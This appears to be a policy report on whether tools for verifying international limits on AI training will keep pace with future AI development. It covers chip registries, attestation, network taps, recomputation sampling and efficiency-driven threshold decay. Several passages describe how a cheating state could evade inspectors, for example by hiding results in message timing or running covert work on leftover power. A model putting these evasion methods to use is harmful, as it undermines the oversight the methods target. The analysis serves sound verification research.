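# Will AI verification tools built now fit the AI development of the future?

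## The verification problem and what today's tools take for granted

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Arms control treaties have depended on it for decades, and over the last few years a small research field has tried to develop an equivalent for artificial intelligence. Governments may come to want a limit on how fast or how far advanced AI develops. But a state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats loses ground in a technology that both regard as vital to their security, so neither is likely to hold back for long on the other's word.

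*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that the other is following the rules, typically because it would reveal a violation. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants states to halt the development of superhuman AI. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, verification is also meant to deter violations and let an honest party demonstrate its compliance without giving up its secrets.

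### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In training, the developer sets the weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting them a little after each batch. The whole process, from the first adjustment to the finished weights, is called a training run. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. In the textbook picture, a developer trains a model once, over weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange their adjustments over very fast links. Inference happens every time somebody uses the model, and one answer occupies a few chips for seconds.

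Compute means the computing work, or the computing hardware, behind both activities. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a yardstick, is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 more than 300 years and ten thousand of them about twelve days. In practice, ten thousand would need a month or more, because real runs achieve only part of the rated speed.

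A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a ban, a duty to notify someone or a duty to run safety tests. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both set such thresholds.

### Why chips became the thing to watch

Most governments would presumably rather limit what models can do than how much computation went into them, but they lack the tools. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to an outside party. Testing a finished model from the outside is not much further along. According to MIRI's 2026 plain-language *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

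That leaves the ingredients of AI, which are algorithms, data and chips. Anyone can copy and hide algorithms and data, but chips are physical objects, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for starting with them. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) require chips, and the compute used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are hard to conceal, and inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. A state can also withhold chips from a buyer, but not an idea that has already leaked. Few firms make chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

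Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, a refinement that shaped much later work. They argue that covert buildings may be hard to find, that many buildings can act as one data centre, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

It is still unclear whether the checking would work between hostile states. For mechanisms inside the chips, expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

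### A reference deal

The reference deal in this report is a hypothetical agreement between two rival states, each with its own AI industry. Each state must declare all its large clusters of AI chips, including their locations and the type and number of chips. Each must also either cap training runs at a compute threshold or declare every run above the threshold before it begins.

The published proposal closest to the reference deal is the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training with FLOP thresholds and track chips to check compliance. The draft would also restrict dangerous AI research, which the reference deal leaves out because most current tools address chips and training runs.

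Checking compliance would take three steps under Scher and Thiergart's scheme. The parties first locate the chips, through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories. They then rule out facilities that could not support a large training run. Finally, for the remaining facilities, each state keeps a register of what its chips did, the other side verifies samples of the register, and the declaring state argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

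The last step is the demanding one. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s. Running at their rated speed for a year, they could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, roughly 300 times a threshold of 10^25. To rule out one hidden run of that size, the state must account for all but about a third of one per cent of its capacity. Real training runs use chips at less than their rated speed, which widens the margin to perhaps one per cent. A threshold of 10^26 would make the margin ten times wider, so states can make the accounting easier by accepting a looser limit.

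### Five assumptions

The reference deal makes sense only if five things are true of AI development, at least roughly.

1. Capability follows training compute. A cap on FLOP reduces danger only if models trained with less compute are less capable. MIRI calls training compute a useful though imperfect proxy, and expects states to have to adjust which hardware counts as AI compute as algorithms improve.

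2. Training is a discrete run that an inspector can tell apart from inference. A threshold needs something with a beginning and an end to apply to. The hardware does not settle the matter, since most chips that run models can also train them, and a state that claims to use a hall full of chips only for inference has to prove it. Scher and Thiergart confined their analysis to pre-training, the large first stage of training, and warned that future agreements might have to cover inference and the later stages too.

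3. Large training runs happen at a few large sites. This describes developers who have nothing to hide. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban would itself change the pattern, because a cheating state would spread its run over many modest sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. The deal gives violators a reason to make the assumption false.

4. The chips are of known types and come from a concentrated supply chain. Counting works only if a state cannot obtain uncounted chips. China is building its own chip industry, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks that appear in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, put it "probably many years behind".

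5. Human researchers set the pace. Inspection schedules and periodic revisions of a threshold suppose that methods change at a speed people can follow. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI systems, could break that link, and it could also yield progress through many small experiments that never approach the threshold.

Few people in the field would argue that all five assumptions are permanent. Scher and Thiergart themselves listed algorithmic progress, distributed training (one model trained across separate sites) and highly capable AI systems among the core difficulties. The open questions are how far each assumption has already weakened and which tools depend on it.

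### Three ways a tool can fail

A verification tool can fail because it misses the activity altogether, as with smuggled chips in an undeclared building. More inspectors, better intelligence or tighter control of chip factories may fix such failures of detection.

An accounting failure is different in kind because inspectors see every part of the system but still cannot add the parts up. Suppose the 100,000 chips above are divided among 100 declared sites. If each site leaves a third of one per cent of its annual capacity unexplained, no single register looks suspicious, yet together the gaps amount to 10^25 FLOP. This is a problem if a cheater might be able to combine that scattered capacity into a useful training run, which is a technical question about distributed training.

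A tool can also fail on relevance, by correctly measuring something that no longer matters. Suppose developers learn to reach the capability that worried the negotiators with a tenth of the compute. Every declaration under the reference deal could be true and every meter accurate, and both states could still build the systems the deal was meant to prevent. Better instruments do not help, because the fault is in the rule. This is also the hardest failure to notice, because the inspection record looks the same as it would under a working agreement. The parties would learn of it only from some other source, such as tests of the models themselves.

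The kind of failure depends on which assumption breaks. If capability stops following training compute, or if AI systems take over the research, the tools mainly lose relevance. New chip suppliers threaten detection. Training over many small sites can defeat detection when the sites fall below the size that states must declare, and can defeat accounting when they do not. If the line between training and inference blurs, accounting suffers first, because nobody can say which chip-hours count, and relevance eventually suffers as well.

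### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no state had publicly accepted a cap on AI training that another state could verify. The United States and China, which build the most advanced systems, had announced no cap at all. They had talks, a channel for reporting incidents, and an unspecified promise to do more. Separately, American companies had made voluntary commitments to the US government.

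The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recounts that on 28 July, in an appeal titled "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The reference deal handles automated development worse than any other activity.

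The United States and China formalised the dialogue in late September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Each provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither text limits AI development or contains anything that could be inspected.

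The White House Accord followed within days. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) pledged to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and form independent oversight committees. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a White House meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards and a first committee review by 31 January 2027. An auditor that a company hires to monitor its models provides some check, but it gives Beijing no assurance about American training runs, and no Chinese company has signed the Accord.

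In November, US officials spoke more warmly about cooperating with China on AI, but the talks produced little of substance. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* observed that no written statement from the talks included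 this understanding, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

AI firms have voluntarily slowed some work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the company's next model and outlined possible US legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. An inspector could not enforce such a rule with a chip register, because the rule depends on what a model is doing rather than how much compute went into it.

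Observers disagree about whether an international deal is near, or even necessary. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July, thought binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now, and proposed that each country improve safety for its own reasons while keeping the other informed. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not draw on American advances. It concludes that the United States could regulate alone without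 necessarily losing its lead. On that view, verification between states is less urgent. That reasoning holds only while the lead lasts, and a unilateral slowdown would not directly limit Chinese development.

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they surveyed needed years of research first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that, on the most optimistic estimate, a hardware mechanism begun in December 2026 would reach production at scale around the end of 2028. The mechanism would have to suit the way AI is being developed by then.

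## How the tools being built now work

A state could cheat on the reference deal in four ways. It could lie about what its declared chips did. It could declare its work honestly and hope nobody noticed that the work broke the rules. It could do undeclared work on declared chips. Or it could build a large cluster and never declare it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) organise their account of verification around these four routes in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. They judge a verification system by its weakest coverage, because a cheater needs only one route and will choose the one that inspectors watch least well.

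Chip registries and location checks are meant to detect undeclared clusters, while attestation, network taps, recomputation and power meters are meant to check what known chips are doing. Employees and intelligence agencies may find evidence of any kind of cheating.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

A chip registry lists every AI chip above some level of performance, with its type, owner and location. Inspectors compare the list with factory output and with what they find in data centres. Baker and colleagues describe a chain of custody in which inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting small owners. Between visits, cameras that reveal any tampering would monitor the data centres, as they already do at nuclear sites.

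The registry helps verify a state's claim that it has no large undeclared cluster. It records how many chips the state has and where they are, but not what they compute. States have accepted comparable disclosure before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The state has to open its data centres and, ideally, its chip factories to inspectors. The weak point is chips bought before the registry began, which inspectors have to trace after the fact.

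Checking a chip's location by signal delay could replace some of the visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret stored inside the chip, and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 over optical fibre, where light travels more slowly. Several servers in different places narrow the area. A state can make a chip appear farther from a server than it is by delaying the reply, but it cannot speed the reply up to make the chip appear nearer.

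Scher and Thiergart note that the check discloses only a chip's general location and needs no physical access. It does need a key that the state cannot extract, because a state that had the key could move the chip and have an ordinary computer at the declared address answer for it. They therefore expect location checks to require better-protected chips. Even a secure check would only place a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres across. That may show that the chip has left the country, which helps enforce export controls. Under the reference deal, though, the likelier offence is moving chips to another building in the same country, which the check could miss.

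### Attestation inside the chip

Attestation relies on security features that manufacturers build into the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties agree on a program, run it on data that neither shows the other, and receive a signed result. Verification could combine the two, with the approved software logging which code, data and model weights the chip used, and the chip signing a certificate of the log. An inspector could then confirm that a given answer came from a given model without seeing the model.

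Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because with every other technical tool, inspectors have to infer the chip's activity from outside. It also reveals very little beyond the certificates. But the inspectors have to trust a chip that their rival owns and may have designed and manufactured.

Versions of the technology are already on sale. Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the designers that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run safety tests with Anthropic without exposing either side's secrets. Developers also have their own reasons to want it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that attestation protects a company against insiders who might tamper with a model. It also notes that Anthropic has promised a prototype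 for signing outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights.

The security record is poor, however. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

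### Taps, and running the work again

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Taps can be installed in existing data centres. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya counts this as their main advantage over mechanisms inside chips. Ordinary taps are a mature product. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, and about a hundred American telecoms providers have installed a probe that lets police carry out lawful intercepts.

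Inspectors check the copied data by recomputation. They take a piece of declared work, run it again on hardware they trust and compare the results. Two honest runs of the same model can differ in the last digits, and occasionally in a word of the answer, because chips round numbers and add them in varying order. Engineers can either accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or force every run to add in the same order, which usually slows the computation.

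Choosing trusted hardware is a political problem as well as a technical one. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya advises the field to largely give up on processors that both rivals would trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own machines, all the machines receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room until their outputs agree. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which have no circuitry that could hide anything.

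### A worked example: "we only serve the approved model"

Suppose a state claims that one of its data centres is used only to serve a model that both sides have approved. It has already given the inspectors a hash of the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint of the file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. In Cankaya's design, the check then runs as follows.

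1. A user's request reaches a group of chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves by the same cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes of the passing data in batches and sends the inspectors only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the state an identical copy, so the state can confirm that nothing else went out.
3. The state keeps the data itself and writes a manifest, which matches stretches of hashes to pieces of work, such as one answer to one request.
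4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The state cannot rewrite the record at this point, because altered data would no longer match the hashes.
5. The state puts the data, the model and the settings it used into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre. The room contains separate machines from the state, the inspectors and a third party.
6. Each machine checks the data against the hashes, runs the approved model on the recorded request and compares the result with the recorded answer.
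7. If the machines agree on a verdict, a filtered link releases it. When nothing is wrong, the inspectors receive only the hashes they asked about.

The state fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hashes. If the data matches but the approved model gives a different answer, the state may have served another model or there may have been a technical fault, and the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the machines disagree, in which case no verdict leaves the room.

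The machines that rerun the model are ordinary AI chips, which neither side can fully vet. Cankaya's solution gives these chips only the request and uses a much simpler device to compare their output with the original answer. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the original answer.

The inspectors do not need to rerun everything. Suppose a fraction *f* of the recorded work is illicit, and they check *n* pieces chosen independently at random. Each piece is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* are innocent with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one illicit piece is therefore

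1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one per cent of the work is illicit, 100 checks give a 63% chance of catching it and 300 checks give 95%. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the illicit share of the work. This number doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so 300 checks are as good for a billion answers as for a million. In the reference deal, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP took up about a third of one per cent of the declared capacity, and catching it with 95% confidence would take about 900 checks. The same arithmetic applies to inspectors sampling a chip registry. If one chip in a hundred is missing, 300 random checks will probably reveal it.

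The formula treats all pieces as equal, so the inspectors must sample in proportion to computing work. Otherwise, a cheater could put the illicit share into a few very large jobs. The formula also assumes that the inspectors recognise every illicit piece they draw. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks.

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare violations. If one answer in ten million helps somebody build a weapon, a random sample of ten thousand answers has a 0.1% chance of including one. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect.

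More checks produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If even one in a million checks of honest workloads failed by accident, the two governments would have an unexplained mismatch to argue over every day or so. Too many false alarms would wreck the agreement, and a cheater could pass off a real violation as another malfunction. The draft proposes that the parties learn the typical faults through testing and agree beforehand on how an investigation escalates.

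Inspectors do have one advantage, which is that a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, while they need to catch it only once. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. By that rule, a 63% chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is severe, but even 99% may not be if the penalty is a diplomatic protest.

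### Work that never crosses the cable

The formula covers only what the tap recorded. A hidden job that sent nothing through the cable would not be in the sample, and one that sent very little would make up a tiny share of the traffic even if it kept half the chips busy. Cankaya would therefore require the state to account for all outgoing traffic with the work it has declared. The state could still hide results in the timing of outgoing messages or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that would strip such hidden signals from the tapped wires.

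Inspectors could also wipe the machines by filling all their memory with random data, then requesting random pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that had kept a hidden model wouldn't have room for all the data and would have to fetch some of it from somewhere slower. Cankaya estimates that this process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. In an early test by Amodo, wiping a single rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

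Taps suit inference better than training. When a model answers questions, a few hundred chips can keep all their heavy traffic among themselves, and only text has to cross the monitored cable. In training, the monitored boundary would have to surround the whole cluster, or the inspectors would have to tap the much faster links between the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties use this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text but not the adjustments that chips exchange in large-scale training. They think this would need physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors would not have to see any code.

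### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors in the data centre measure electricity use, and perhaps heat and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors use these measurements to estimate the total amount of computing, then subtract the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, signs of hidden work might include declared jobs running unnecessarily slowly, chips drawing more power than those jobs need, or a detailed physical signature that doesn't match those jobs.

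These readings reveal far less than network traffic does, though a state would still want to check that a rival's sensor was not also a listening device. The state would have to allow either one sensor per chip, which would be most accurate but require millions of devices, or one per rack, with larger errors. It would also have to disclose enough about its software for inspectors to judge how much power a job should take. Otherwise it could declare a deliberately wasteful version of a program, run an efficient one, and use the leftover power for hidden work.

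Inspectors therefore need both recomputation and meters. Recomputation can confirm that the declared jobs are genuine, but it cannot rule out others. A meter can show that the chips did more work than the state declared, though not what the extra work was. Cankaya doubts that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would be enough on their own to stop covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each workload. Such evidence would help check compliance with many more kinds of rule than the reference deal contains, but the inspected state would have to accept much more equipment.

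### People and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom may reveal information about the work. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

A whistleblower programme could let employees confidentially read parts of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person and report anything false, perhaps for a reward. Interviews may expose a violation even when the employee is trying to conceal it, for example when two people's accounts conflict. Both methods can support almost any claim about chips, models or training. The inspected state has to give inspectors access to its staff and not punish those who speak. It also has to accept some risk to its secrets, which the parties can limit by agreeing on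 the questions in advance.

These methods are cheap and have long-standing precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A government could assign the violation to a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know about it.

National technical means do not depend on the other side's cooperation. Satellites can spot the construction and waste heat of large data centres, and intelligence agencies can intercept communications, penetrate networks and recruit sources. Baker and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, but they treat satellite images as a supplement because a state can build underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking building. A government that catches a violation through a secret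 source may also be unable to prove it to anybody else without losing the source.

### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The methods in each layer could together cover all four routes to cheating, so a fully developed layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups.

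The argument for using several layers is that even mediocre ones can work well together if they fail independently. If each layer had an even chance of catching a given violation, a cheater would get past three layers one time in eight and past six one time in 64. The layers can also protect one another. For instance, a government that wanted to sabotage a chip's security features would have to involve people at the chip company. A manufacturing expert interviewed for the paper said many employees there would normally know about a change to an existing design. Any of those employees could become a whistleblower.

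But some of the layers could fail together. Taps and analog sensors both depend on physical control of the building and on machines that inspectors can trust to analyse the evidence, so a successful attack on the building's security or on those machines could disable both layers at once. Fewer layers cover undeclared clusters, because inspectors cannot tap or meter a building that nobody has found. Baker and colleagues propose covering these clusters with chips and servers that stop working without regular proof of compliance, but until manufacturers build them, inspectors would have only custody checks, employees and intelligence.

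The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and is presented as early work that has not yet been formally reviewed. It outlines a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, but states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, according to the paper. In the near term, that leaves a system of three layers, all of which depend on people.

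### The pilots

Two firms are implementing parts of these designs on real hardware. Both stand to benefit if the field grows, and neither has published results from a complete system.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, a more capable version of the H100. The system uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers against a trusted copy of the model while allowing for small numerical differences between honest runs. Amodo is also working on tap design, hashing of network traffic, power analysis and memory wipes. It is investigating whether engineers can split the light in a data centre's fastest cables without degrading the signal. Cankaya thinks the answer will decide whether inspectors can tap those cables quickly and at reasonable cost, which matters most for monitoring training.

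Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a test site inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the project starts with two servers of eight H100s each and will last 18 months. It tests claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded.

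Lucid's design relies on attestation more than Amodo's does. A separate controller starts before the server, checks the server's low-level software and signs its power readings. The processors attest to the model they have loaded, and a special network card limits and records the volume of traffic without storing the traffic itself. Another machine in the cluster compares all of this with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Lucid also plans to develop a recomputation system on its partners' clusters.

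The project's most useful feature is that the institute plans the attacks on the system and Lucid does not see the plan beforehand. The attacks include falsified power readings, forged attestations and physical tampering. The two sides agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures, before the tests begin. However, Lucid chose the opening claims and set its own pass marks, one of which is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most ten per cent. On the 100,000 chips of the reference deal, an error of that size could hide about 3 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for some thirty training runs at a threshold of 10^25. A meter that passed Lucid's test could show that a supposedly idle hall was in use, but it could not rule out a hidden training run.

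Lucid acknowledges that the result is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the system cannot address undeclared hardware. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid describes the project as just starting. Lucid also offers researchers a separate test space in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the space has one cabinet installed, with no guarantee of AI chips.

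### Readiness and lead times

Published estimates of when the tools will be ready vary in kind. Some are forecasts and others are a builder's goals.

| Tool | State of development | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with inspections | Inspectors could use existing technology | Immediate, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Location checks by signal delay | Design; likely needs better-protected chips | No date |
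| Attestation in chips | On sale, but probably breakable by a state | Two years to never, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's survey of experts |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps in commercial use; secure treaty version is a design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*) |
| Recomputation | Prototype under construction | Attack-tested within 18 months, as a goal (Lucid Computing) |
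| Power and other analog sensors | Meters exist; reliable estimates of computing work do not | Prototype tested within 18 months, as a goal (Lucid Computing) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established in other fields | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| National technical means | In use | None needed |

The short estimates for taps need particular care because a demonstration device shows only that the idea works on a bench. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could deploy in weeks or months, for less than ten per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than one per cent, but these are design requirements, not predictions. Scher and Thiergart gave a longer figure for a related device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each existing chip. They estimated that engineers could design and test it in under two years.

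Amodo's progress report on the field found, in Lucid Computing's summary, significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation but very little on turning them into a working installation. Amodo grades the security of the recomputation servers, the assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits as not on track. Attack tests of recomputation had not started. Firms that do this work have some reason to emphasise how much remains, but Baker and colleagues, who do not sell equipment, also found that most of the research problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

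Attack tests take time that the estimates often leave out. Baker and colleagues recommend that the best available attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, try to break pilot versions before manufacture starts. If a pilot fails, its designers have to repair it. After testing, manufacturers would have to produce taps and sensors for a stock of chips that, by Baker and colleagues' figures, was already growing by millions a year in 2023. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch the installation.

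## Efficiency gains and fixed compute thresholds

Even if all of these tools worked, inspectors could not use them to tell whether the threshold in the reference deal was still in the right place. The right threshold depends on how much compute a developer needs to build a dangerous model, and that amount has been falling since at least 2012. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for this fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, although better training data also contributes to it.

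### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a model of a certain capability needs N0 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a model of the same capability needs

N(t) = N0 / g^t.

The requirement has fallen a hundredfold when g^t reaches 100, which takes

t = ln 100 / ln g years.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold fall takes about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6 and 1.1 years if g is 60. A training run that once needed 10^25 FLOP would then need 10^23. At rated speed, a hundred H100s could finish it in twelve days, a job that used to take ten thousand H100s the same time.

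Efficiency gains make the long lead times for verification tools a bigger problem. If negotiators chose a threshold in December 2026 and the equipment to check it was ready two years later, the compute needed for the capability they had in mind would have fallen by a factor of 9 at g = 3, 36 at g = 6 and 3,600 at g = 60. At g = 3, the parties might cover the gap by choosing a cautious threshold, but at g = 60 the agreement would be obsolete before the first inspection.

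### How researchers estimate the rate

Much of the field started from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from tests of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predict text. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and the amount of text it learned from, and theirs let both inputs become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months, which makes g about 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out improvements to the later stages.

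Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, cites Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year and a study that found about 3x for openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

A later estimate draws on a much wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They assumed that

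C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

g = exp(Δb / k).

The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their day, so g was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

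The result is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a g of about 4 and Llama 3.1 gives about 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range for g is 1 to 50. If g is 1, a threshold would never go out of date, while if g is 50, the hundredfold fall would take 14 months.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates g by picking a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finding the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and drawing a line through them. The slope gives g for that score. Repeating this for a dozen scores, using models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median g of 16 and a weighted average of about 60.

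The results for single scores in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* ranged from about 2× a year to about 30,000×, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficiency with enormous amounts of compute, were driving the result. Without them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, whose questions also leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to have reasoning training, which lets them make up for less training compute with more inference. Even so, the critic thought 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress, and the critic's own forecast for one benchmark score implied a fall of nearly thirteenfold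 in a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | 1.1 |

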